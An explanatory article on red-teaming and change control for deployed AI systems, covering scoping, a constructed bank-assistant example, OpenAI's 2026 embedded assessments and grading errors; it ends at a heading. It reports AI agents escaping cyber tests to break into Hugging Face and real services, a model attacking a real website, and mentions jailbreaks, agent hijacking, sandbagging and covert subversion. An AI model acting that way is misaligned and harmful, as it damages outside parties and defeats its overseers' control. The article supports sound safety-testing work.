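# Red-Teaming and Change Control for Deployed AI Systems

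## What are red-teaming and change control, and why does a deployed AI system need both?

Red-teaming an AI system is a structured search for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, in which people, software or both act as adversaries. Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to record, assess, test and approve a change to a system before the change goes live, and to reverse it if necessary. Red-teaming comes from war games and computer security, and change control from missile engineering. Developers have reason to combine them because they keep changing a system after its release. They partly retrain it, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools, so earlier tests were run on a different version from the one people now use.

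### What a deployed system consists of

Training produces a *model*. The model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron acts on the next. Most people use a model only as part of a larger *system*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

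A *deployed system* is everything that produces the behaviour users see. It includes the model's weights, the *system prompt* (instructions the operator places before every conversation), classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, tools such as a web browser or a payment service, any memory kept between conversations, and the software that runs the model and delivers its replies.

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from another company. The retailer can't change the model's weights, but it can change the chatbot's behavior by changing the parts around the model. The model computes each reply from its weights and all the text it receives, including the system prompt. If the retailer deletes the line that limits the chatbot to questions about orders, the chatbot may start to give advice about medicines. If the retailer adds a classifier that checks outputs,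 the model can still generate the same harmful paragraph, but the user sees a refusal when the classifier catches it. If the retailer gives the chatbot access to the payment service, a manipulated chatbot can pay a refund, whereas without tools it could only falsely promise one.

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Some safeguards are in the model's weights, such as trained refusals. Others are outside the weights, such as classifiers around the model and account checks outside it. Because safeguards are in different places, an operator can switch one off without noticing that others relied on it. For the same reason, a model's name is a poor label for what a company proposes to release. A better unit is the *launch candidate*, which is the exact version and configuration up for release, including its weights, prompt, classifiers and their settings, and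 tools.

### What red-teaming is

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, defines red-teaming in *What is Red Teaming?* as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". Probing means that a tester tries something, reads the reply and uses it to choose the next attempt.

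A *benchmark*, by contrast, has questions and scoring fixed in advance, so anyone can compare two models, or two versions of one model, on the same scale. But it can only find failures that its designers thought to ask about. It also becomes less useful over time, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models on the very questions later used to evaluate them. Red-teaming can find failures nobody had listed, but its results are harder to compare because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, manual probing depends on the creativity of the prober. Each method can also inform the other. When Microsoft's testers found a bad reply in Bing Chat, the company used it as a seed for a larger set of test questions that could be run at scale.

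A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, whether or not the finished product would let anyone do it. The boundary with red-teaming is thin, and one of the Forum's own cases has features of both. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tried to establish whether its model could help someone cause harm by biological means. The company taught them how to *jailbreak* the model, that is, to write inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent, and gave them an interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools active on its public products. The experts found that the model could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge. Because part of the model's protection had been removed, this set-up could not show how much of that knowledge a member of the public could have extracted from the product.

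A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, usually through a flaw in its software, settings or access controls. An AI red team may also look for such flaws, since the Forum's definition includes threats to infrastructure, but much of what it finds involves no such flaw. For example, a chatbot can give dangerous instructions to a user who has invented a harmless reason for wanting them, even when the surrounding code runs as its programmers intended.

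Red-teaming is the practice of appointing someone to play the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that ran simulations for the US government, kept the colours, using red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams that simulated attacks on classified computer systems, and after the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon and the CIA set up units to challenge accepted views. AI developers borrowed the term from computer security. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming event.

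Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is narrower than the military practice it came from. Military red teams, they say, questioned plans and assumptions before anyone acted on them, whereas AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model and neglect the product, the organisation and the people around it. The criticism is partly right, since a red team that sees only a bare model will miss the retailer's refund problem. But it does not apply to every exercise, and Microsoft tested Bing Chat as a whole application, with its protective measures in place. It is hard to tell how common the narrow version is, because Majumdar and colleagues rely on earlier critiques and the example of computer security and do not count exercises.

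### What change control is

In the late 1950s, the first series of test flights of the US Air Force's Atlas intercontinental missile brought three successes and five failures. *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson, 2002) describes one of the causes. In the rush to fix problems, launch crews, contractors and Air Force staff had modified missiles without recording the changes, so the missile on the launch pad no longer matched the engineers' design. Faulty parts and human error caused failures too. The undocumented changes also made the tests less useful, because engineers could learn little about a design from the flight of a missile that differed from it in unknown ways.

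The remedy was *configuration control*, a reporting procedure that tied every design change to the matching hardware change. It built on the "design freeze" of aircraft engineering, the point after which engineers could alter a design only by formal request, and on Boeing's "change board", which made sure that every affected department reviewed a change and set aside the resources for it. The Air Force established the procedure on its Minuteman missile in the autumn of 1959 and extended it to Atlas soon afterwards. Johnson gives an example of why the board needs so many members. If the engineer in charge of electrical power moves a subsystem from 5 volts to 7, every component that draws on that power must also change, and the people who build those components need to know beforehand.

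Minuteman met its cost and schedule targets, and Johnson gives configuration management much of the credit. He also points out that Minuteman burned solid fuel, which eliminated the leaks and turbine problems of the earlier missiles. We therefore cannot tell from Minuteman's success how much configuration management achieved by itself.

Computer security later adopted the vocabulary. The central idea is the baseline. The *baseline configuration* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time, and that can change "only through change control procedures". Under a NIST security control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, someone proposes and justifies a change, others test and review it, and a board decides what happens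 to it. The control also covers changes that nobody scheduled or authorised, the kind that had troubled Atlas.

An ordinary software patch shows the whole sequence. A supplier issues a fix for the operating system on a company's servers. The staff check which applications depend on the part that the fix alters, and install it first in a test environment isolated from the live one. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011, updated 2019) describes this use of a test environment. If the tests go well, the board approves the patch and the staff roll it out. If the live servers then malfunction, the staff restore the previous version, which is called a *rollback*. They can do this only because the old baseline is on record.

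### Why a red-team result belongs to one version

The NIST guide treats a system as a set of configuration items, the parts that an organisation identifies and places under control:

System = {CI₁, CI₂, … CIₙ}

For an AI product, the items would be the weights, system prompt, classifiers, tools, memory and serving software. A red-team result strictly applies only to the set that was tested. If any item changes, the result carries over to the new system only on the assumption that the change makes no difference to the harm in question.

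Missile engineers could often check an assumption of this kind on paper, because a drawing would show which components drew on the 7-volt supply. AI developers have no equivalent drawing because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a deep-learning model learns its task from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Nobody can look up which of its behaviours depend on a given sentence of the system prompt or a given round of further training, so the developer has to run the system again to find out. Change control for AI therefore relies heavily on testing. It needs red-teaming in particular because a fixed set of tests can reveal whether an old failure has come back, but finding a new failure created by the change requires a search.

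The Frontier Model Forum describes a rare case of a company testing one model in two settings, Microsoft's work on Bing Chat. First, more than 20 specialists probed GPT-4 without Microsoft's own protective measures and listed the risks they found. Then more than 50 specialists tested the Bing Chat application during development, with protective measures built in and a new round of testing each week. They started from the existing list and still found new risks. Microsoft concluded that it had to test both the model and the application. That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is imperfect because the second team was more than twice as large and had the first team's list to build on. Some of the new risks may already have been present in the model on its own.

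The same caution applies to reading a *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and known limits at release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 summarised the work of 41 outside experts, who had used early versions of the model and versions whose protective measures were still in development. Some of their findings therefore describe predecessors of the released system and may have been out of date, for better or worse, when the card was published. Later updates widen the gap between the card and the system. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who keep a released system current by continual fine-tuning (further training on new material) and by linking the model to outside databases.

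Companies that build on someone else's model face another difficulty. The retailer may leave its own prompt and tools alone for a year while the supplier replaces the model's weights. Under the NIST guide, each component belongs to exactly one system, and the owners of any other systems it supports have neither authority over it nor responsibility for it. If the two companies divide things the same way, the weights belong to the supplier's inventory, and the retailer's own board never reviews changes to them. Those changes still alter the retailer's chatbot and make its red-team findings out of date. The retailer can respond only if it learns of the update.

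Not every edit calls for a new red-team exercise. Anthropic's biosecurity work took six months, and no company could repeat it for each revision of a prompt. Procedures that treat all changes alike also tend to cause backlogs. NASA had this problem on the Apollo programme, which copied the Air Force's system in 1964. Its change boards circulated a "request for impact" before approving the documents that defined how parts built in different places should fit together. By 1968, according to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, so many documents were waiting for approval that officials had become alarmed. Boeing investigated and blamed superfluous material and complicated processing. The NIST guide lets organisations vary the rigour of review by configuration item, so a change to the servers may be examined more strictly than a change to the documentation. Changes to an AI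 system are harder to sort. New weights or a new payment tool plainly put most earlier findings in doubt, and a corrected spelling on a help page does not, but a reworded sentence in the system prompt might or might not, and the length of the edit is no guide.

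## How is a red-team exercise scoped, and who carries it out?

Once an organisation decides that a change calls for a red-team exercise, it writes a *scope*, which records what the exercise is for, which version the testers will attack and what they may do to it. Testers have limited hours, and the scope keeps them focused on the harms that matter to the release. It also defines what counts as a finding before anyone knows the results. These choices have a natural order because each one narrows the next.

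### The release decision and the threat model

A red-team exercise needs a narrower question than "Is the assistant safe?", which no exercise can answer. A question such as whether one launch candidate may go to 5 per cent of customers in March gives the testers a version to attack, a deadline and a person who will act on what they find. OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights, so anyone could download and retrain it. The company therefore asked whether a malicious group could retrain the model until it reached "High" capability in biology or cyber-attack, as OpenAI's internal safety rules define that level. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company did the worst-case retraining itself and asked outside experts to criticise the method, because few organisations beyond the large developers have the equipment to repeat it. Their comments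 changed the final procedure.

The next step is to define the *threat model*, which states who might cause which harm, with what resources and by what route. According to the Frontier Model Forum, experts in Anthropic's biosecurity work first identified the threats that better AI could make worse. They then listed the barriers that stand between a person and serious harm, and devised tasks to test whether a model could help someone past one. This keeps testers from overreacting to alarming text, much of which doesn't remove a barrier.

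OpenAI chose its outside experts for GPT-4 by topic. It picked fields where earlier language models had caused trouble or where users were showing more interest, including chemistry, nuclear risks, law and healthcare. A list of topics is quick to draw up, but each tester then has to imagine the adversary. If one pictures a curious teenager and another a funded criminal group, their findings will not be comparable. A tight threat model avoids this but can miss risks its writers did not foresee. Microsoft left its first round of GPT-4 testing open-ended for that reason, then narrowed the second.

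### What the testers attack, and how much they can see

Testers should attack the launch candidate, but it may not be ready until days before release. They can start on earlier versions and finish on the final one. OpenAI stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a collection of developers' answers to a nonprofit's questionnaire, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early *checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved during training) and final launch candidates.

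The tested configuration should also include the system's tools. Many earlier evaluations prompted a model as if it were a chatbot answering a user, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Such tests reveal little about an agent that can open files or send payments. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should now disclose: the system tested, its tools, the *harness* (the software that runs a model through its tasks and records what happens), the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results.

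Testers often ask for a version with some safeguards switched off. If they fail to get dangerous information from the complete product, either the model lacks the information or the safeguards held it back. The difference matters because a new jailbreak could later defeat the safeguards and expose any dangerous information the model has. A second round without the safeguards shows which explanation is correct. It also saves the hours that experts would otherwise spend getting past refusals.

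OpenAI gave its cyber and biology testers GPT-5 both with and without its safety measures. It also asked a panel of biology experts to work with a *helpful-only* model, one trained to answer any request, and judge how much it would help a novice compared with an expert. OpenAI calls this expert probing and uses "red-teaming" only for attacks on particular safeguards, while the Forum's wider definition covers both.

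Deciding how much access testers get is separate from deciding which configuration they test. Testing only through the public interface is realistic because testers have the same access as an ordinary attacker, but they can't tell which component of the product refused a request. Some of OpenAI's GPT-5 assessors could also read the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. They used it to look for *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Access to training data and source code lets testers see which behaviour the developer's training process rewarded.

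The level of access testers get should depend on the claim they are testing. With only a chat window, they can show that a stranger can get past a safeguard, but they can't show that training never rewarded deception, however long they test. Each extra system opened to outsiders takes time to negotiate and adds another route by which weights or trade secrets might leak.

### Hours, severity and the rules of the exercise

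The threat model also determines who should be on the team and for how long. Anthropic's panel of biosecurity experts gave about six hours a week in total, which may be all that such scarce specialists can spare. But if the threat model assumes an organised group with a month to spend, a two-day exercise tests the system against a weaker adversary. Dividing the hours among the threats beforehand also helps, because otherwise testers may spend most of their time on whichever threat is easiest to make progress on. The budget also has to cover use of the model, which can cost more than the testers' time when attacks are automated.

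Next, the two sides should define what counts as a violation and set a severity scale before the first probe. Once testing starts, people who want to release the system have a reason to call a serious finding minor, and testers who have found little have a reason to exaggerate its severity.

Flaws are hard to grade because some that seem trivial separately are serious in combination. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers found two new security flaws and at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. On further analysis, they combined the flaws with a *hijacking* attack, in which planted text redirects an agent. The combination succeeded about half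 the time, and it could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A good scale therefore bases grades on the harm an attacker can reach, and has testers grade again when findings combine.

The last entries in the scope cover how the environment is isolated, when testers must stop, and who may publish. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, written for outside researchers who report security flaws, is a usable model for some of this. Researchers may test only in-scope systems and use only their own accounts. If they reach anyone else's data, they must stop, delete their copies and report it. They must keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Publication terms belong in the scope because a developer has most reason to delay a report after a bad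 result.

### A constructed example: the bank's assistant

The following scoping sheet is invented. A bank plans to release a customer-service assistant, built on a rented model, that can read account records but cannot move money.

| Decision | Entry on the sheet |
|---|---|
| Release decision | Whether to open the assistant to 5% of customers on 1 March. The head of digital banking decides, on a report due 15 February. |
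| Threat models | A: a signed-in customer tries to see another customer's records. B: a thief with an unlocked phone wants enough detail to pass the bank's telephone identity check. C: an outsider gets misleading text into a record that the assistant will read. D: an honest customer acts on a wrong balance or fee. |
| Configuration | Named model version, system prompt revision 14, input and output classifiers at launch settings, read-only records tool. A second round runs with the output classifier off. |
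| Access | Customer chat window, system prompt, source code of the records tool, and a log of every record it fetches. No weights or training data, which the supplier keeps. |
| Team and hours | Two of the bank's security staff, one fraud investigator, two contracted specialists. Five people for ten days at six hours a day make 300 hours: A 120, B 60, C 80, D 40. |
| Violation | The tool fetches a record of anyone but the signed-in customer; or a reply gives details that would pass the telephone check; or a reply states a figure that differs from the ledger. |
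| Severity | Critical: another customer's data reach the user. High: the tool fetches such data but a safeguard stops the reply, or a thief could pass the telephone check. Medium: a wrong figure that a customer could act on. Critical and high findings block release until the bank has repaired the fault and retested. |
| Environment | A copy of the bank's systems with invented customers and no route to live records, the payment network or the internet. Someone who did not build it checks this each morning. |
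| Stop conditions | Any real customer's data appear, or the system contacts an address that is not on the approved list. One named person can halt everything. |
| Publication | The contractors may publish methods and conclusions after 90 days. The bank may remove personal data and unrepaired flaws, but not unfavourable conclusions. |

Another bank might judge several of these entries differently. Threat B involves no jailbreak. The assistant shows a customer's details in that customer's own session, as its designers intended, and the harm occurs when someone else is holding the phone. A team that only looked for ways past the model's refusals would miss this threat, and the fix is a product change, such as hiding part of each account number. Threat D has no adversary, so some organisations would move it to ordinary quality testing. The bank keeps it here because a wrong fee could reach thousands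 of people, but gives it the fewest hours.

The second round matters most for threat A. Imagine that on the third day, with the output classifier off, a tester gets the assistant to display the balance of an invented customer. When the tester repeats the attempt on the complete system, the assistant refuses. The log shows that the tool fetched the invented customer's record both times, so only the classifier keeps customers from seeing each other's accounts, and it must catch every case. The sheet already classes this as high severity, so the release waits until the bank has limited the tool to the signed-in customer's own records, even if a manager with a deadline thinks the refusal shows that the system works.

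The bank settled on 300 hours because that was all it could manage before 15 February, not because it had calculated how many were needed. The report on the exercise should include this, because a longer exercise might have found more problems.

### Who does the testing

Most of the choices above become easier or harder depending on who the testers are. An internal team knows the system, has full access to it and can start immediately. Microsoft's weekly rounds on Bing Chat depended on this, since each week colleagues building measurements and safeguards acted on the testers' findings. But an internal team works for the organisation that wants to release the system, and it may share the designers' assumptions about what users will do.

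Contracted specialists bring skills that the developer lacks, and sometimes their own test environments. Irregular, a security company, runs cyber exercises for several AI developers. SecureBio supplies a test of virology knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment most useful when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is specialised or classified. It concedes that few organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely. Developers therefore tend to use the same few contractors, and a contractor that loses one large client may have trouble replacing it.

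Government institutes can draw on national-security expertise that no company has, and they do not depend on the developer for income. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, so OpenAI still decides what to share and when. For ChatGPT Agent, CAISI used early access to understand the product's design and then attacked the released version. OpenAI could fix the flaws found at that stage, but the product was already in use, so those findings could not have prevented its launch.

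*Embedded assessors* are employees of an outside organisation who work temporarily on the developer's premises, using its internal systems. In principle, they combine an outsider's independence with an insider's view. The first detailed test of whether developers will permit both came in late 2026.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cyber-security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic later promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the work as part of its commitments under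 the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between US developers and the government.

The blogger thezvi reproduces many of the published terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Three of the four concern *alignment*, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends, and the fourth concerns the inner workings of models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewards *subversion* (a model working covertly against its developer's controls), whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, and staff chosen by OpenAI |
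| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning* (training by reward), including failures that existing tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI; their raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
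| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, in order to monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with no published detail |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and both sides intend a further assessment in early 2027. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second project, about the monitors that check models for bad behaviour, but have not settled its scope. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

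Critics immediately objected that the assessors had less access than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She thinks outsiders find their blind spots by talking to staff. OpenAI answered that no standard for embedded assessment exists yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people beyond the approved list.

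The critics are right on the narrow point that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project is smaller than the broad survey METR proposed in October.

How much the shortfall matters depends on the claim each assessor is testing. Transluce has to judge whether a set of tests covers the right behaviours, and a careful reader with six weeks, the tests and a large number of transcripts can make real progress. Apollo's task is much harder, because one of the claims it must assess is that OpenAI's models have never attempted subversion during internal use, and nobody can support that claim from a small selection of that use. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)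 reported a complaint by Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet and the article gives little context. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo may find evidence of subversion but can't establish that there was none.

thezvi raises a different objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This goes to a gap in the design. All four study models, training runs or tests. The question of whether managers respected the result of a test before a launch belongs to change control, and an assessor would need records of decisions to answer it. For the second Transluce assessment OpenAI has said it intends to share how test results inform releases, which would be a start.

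### Who pays, who sets the limits and who may publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some decline. Transluce, for example, takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks. Refusing a fee removes the most obvious pressure on an assessor, but the assessor still wants to be invited back, especially if it is a nonprofit whose purpose is to study the newest models.

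Other ties are less visible. Apollo built its pilot on earlier joint research with OpenAI, which gives its staff a head start but also means they will be judging a partner. thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks like contract work, and cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which suggests that the company sees these ties as a problem to manage.

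Each assessor negotiated its scope, but OpenAI has most of the control. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce employees who work on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR sets its own priorities, but only within the one training run.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo's staff may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

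OpenAI's firing of three employees who worked on safety, shortly before the announcement, bears on that last rule. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings was improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give employees with doubts good reason to avoid assessors.

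The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to submit any publication for written approval, and treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. An assessor could therefore find a serious problem in an unreleased model and be unable to mention it or explain why.

Under the 2026 agreements, OpenAI can still ask Apollo and Transluce to redact material, including evidence for a conclusion, but both may state publicly that restrictions affected their findings. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency". Transluce will also list what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

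Readers will therefore sometimes know that a report has a gap but not what was left out. The largest gap concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about them. OpenAI has said that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so this restriction covers much of the programme's intended work. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. The committee has authority over the company and can act on the findings, though it may not do so.

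The best-documented case of a short testing window is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, had two days on site at first and six in total after two further invitations. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated well below those of human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its emphasis deserves some caution, but the account of the agents comes from the investigators' own report and posts.

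With more days on site, the three could have asked more questions and checked more of what the agents told them. But if there was as much material as the report suggests, they could not have read it all even in six weeks. More time and better tools for reading transcripts solve different parts of the problem, so an assessor should state both how many days it had and what share of the material a person read.

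### When the test environment failed

A scope describes the boundary of a test, and several exercises in 2026 went beyond theirs. Going out of scope is most dangerous in cyber evaluations, where testers reduce a model's safeguards and instruct it to attack a target.

UK AISI began such an evaluation on 25 July. Its agents had to break into a set of simulated networks and retrieve a hidden item. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute had switched off the classifiers that screen cyber requests and had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could fetch tools as a human attacker would. Its instructions listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but did not cover how the agents could use the open internet. Across the runs, the institute counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the boundary. Two were by an OpenAI model and involved real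 accounts and services outside the test, and the rest were by another developer's model. Security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

Irregular's failure was different because its written scope was sound but the test environment did not match it. Its testers told the models that they had no internet access, and the scope assumed the same, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, so a model attacked the real site and got in.

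Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its past cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from environments supplied by outside testers, according to an SC Media commentary. Two of the affected organisations did not notice until Anthropic told them. In one case, computers outside the test ran harmful software that a model had published while solving its exercise.

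Three cases in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but it understates the problem because failures that share a cause do not occur at random. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a single fault in one evaluation scenario, and ITPro lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. Developers that hire the same supplier are exposed to the same mistakes, and a long record of uneventful runs is poor evidence about the scenario that contains the fault.

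The attack on Hugging Face differs from these cases because the environment was closed and the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Checking the configuration would have exposed Irregular's open connection on the first morning, but it could not have revealed an unknown flaw. A tester also needs live monitoring and someone with the authority to stop the run to deal with flaws of that kind.

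After the incidents, OpenAI began to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, stop conditions and the duty to report incidents. Scopes normally covered most of these already. The UK AISI case shows that a scope should state permitted actions as well as permitted targets. A list of permitted networks doesn't specify whether an agent may open an account with an outside service while trying to reach one of them.

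The commentary in SC Media goes further and borrows from change control. It proposes that every run leave a dated record of the environment version, the network rules actually in force, the list of targets, and the model and safeguards as tested. It also proposes that contracts require a tester to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. These are one writer's proposals, but without such records a supplier that discovers a fault must work out by hand which customers it affected, perhaps after the logs have expired.

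The bank's sheet lacks both provisions. It requires a daily check that the environment is closed but does not require a record of the results, and it does not oblige the contracted specialists to report faults they discover later. Suppose that in May the specialists learn that a tool they brought has been sending test data to an outside address since January. The bank would need the notification clause to learn of the fault, and the run records to find out whether its own exercise was affected.

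## What happens between the first probe and the final report?

In the invented exercise at the bank, the assistant displayed another customer's balance while the output classifier was off. A single harmful reply like this proves little, so before the report is due, the team has to reproduce it, score it and grade its severity. The team then passes the finding to the engineers who can fix the fault, retests the repaired assistant, and keeps the attack as a *regression test*, which staff rerun on each new version to see whether something that worked before has got worse.

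### Finding a fault, and finding it again

Good testers keep notes on failed attempts, because a failure can reveal which safeguard stopped them. Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they used a special interface that showed how the different layers of safeguards had treated a request. Without that information, a tester could spend days rewording a request for the model when a separate classifier was blocking it.

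Once an attack works, the tester repeats it, because a model picks its words partly at random and the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose the bank's tester reruns the attempt 20 times and the balance appears in 7 runs. The tester then rewords the request and asks for other customers' records, to learn whether the attack depends on one particular wording or on a fault in the records tool. For each run, the tester records the model version, prompt revision, classifier settings, full text and tool log. If the record omits the classifier settings, an engineer who tries the attack on the complete system will see a refusal and may close the case.

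The tested configuration matters even when a finding looks decisive. OpenAI's security specialists had GPT-6 Astra try to break into a widely used browser without human guidance, and after 29 hours it had a working attack. They then found that their test build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. If they had stopped at the first success, they would have reported an attack on a less secure browser than the one people use.

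### Scoring, and how graders err

Someone now has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. This is easy for the bank's team, because the tool log shows whether the assistant fetched the wrong record. A rule tied to a log or a recovered file leaves less room for opinion, but it can still count the wrong thing. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and a model earns full credit on a task once it can run arbitrary code on the target. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled. It scored 100% on the test overall, and OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated. ExploitGym, a similar test, also uses a judge model to confirm that the attack used the intended flaw.

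Most harmful replies leave no such trace, so a person or a model has to read them. People tire and apply different standards. A grader without laboratory training may mark a confident but useless protocol as dangerous and miss a short correction that would solve the problem an attacker was stuck on. Experts make fewer of these mistakes, but they may disagree about where danger begins. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set warning levels for three new biology tests, and still describes those levels as preliminary.

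Model graders are cheap and don't tire, but they can make the same mistake thousands of times. OpenAI's health tests score an answer against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet one of them. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. In a test that asks models to find security flaws, the public grading software could not reliably trace an attack to the faulty part of the code, which capped every model's score. OpenAI replaced the software with an agent that reads the whole attempt and checks whether repairing the named files would stop the attack. OpenAI also retired a DNA-design test in which other models supplied the "correct" answers, partly because the test could not distinguish real progress in biology from imitation of those models' mistakes.

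Even a small grading error can swamp the result when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts and 20 of them truly succeed. The grader catches 95% of the real successes, which gives 19, and wrongly flags 3% of the 980 failures, which gives about 29 more. The report would then state an attack success rate of 4.8%, when the true rate is 2%, and most of the flagged replies would be harmless. If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the figure:

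true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.048 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03), or about 2%.

The two error rates have to be estimated by comparing the grader's verdicts with expert judgement. The experts need to read a sample of the replies the grader passed as well as those it flagged, because the flagged replies reveal nothing about its misses. In the example, only one of the 952 unflagged replies is a real success, so a random sample of 200 would probably not contain it. A sensible team therefore adds replies on which the grader was uncertain, and known successes from earlier exercises. It also repeats the comparison for each new version of the model, because a grader that learned to recognise one model's harmful replies may not recognise another's.

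### How serious is it?

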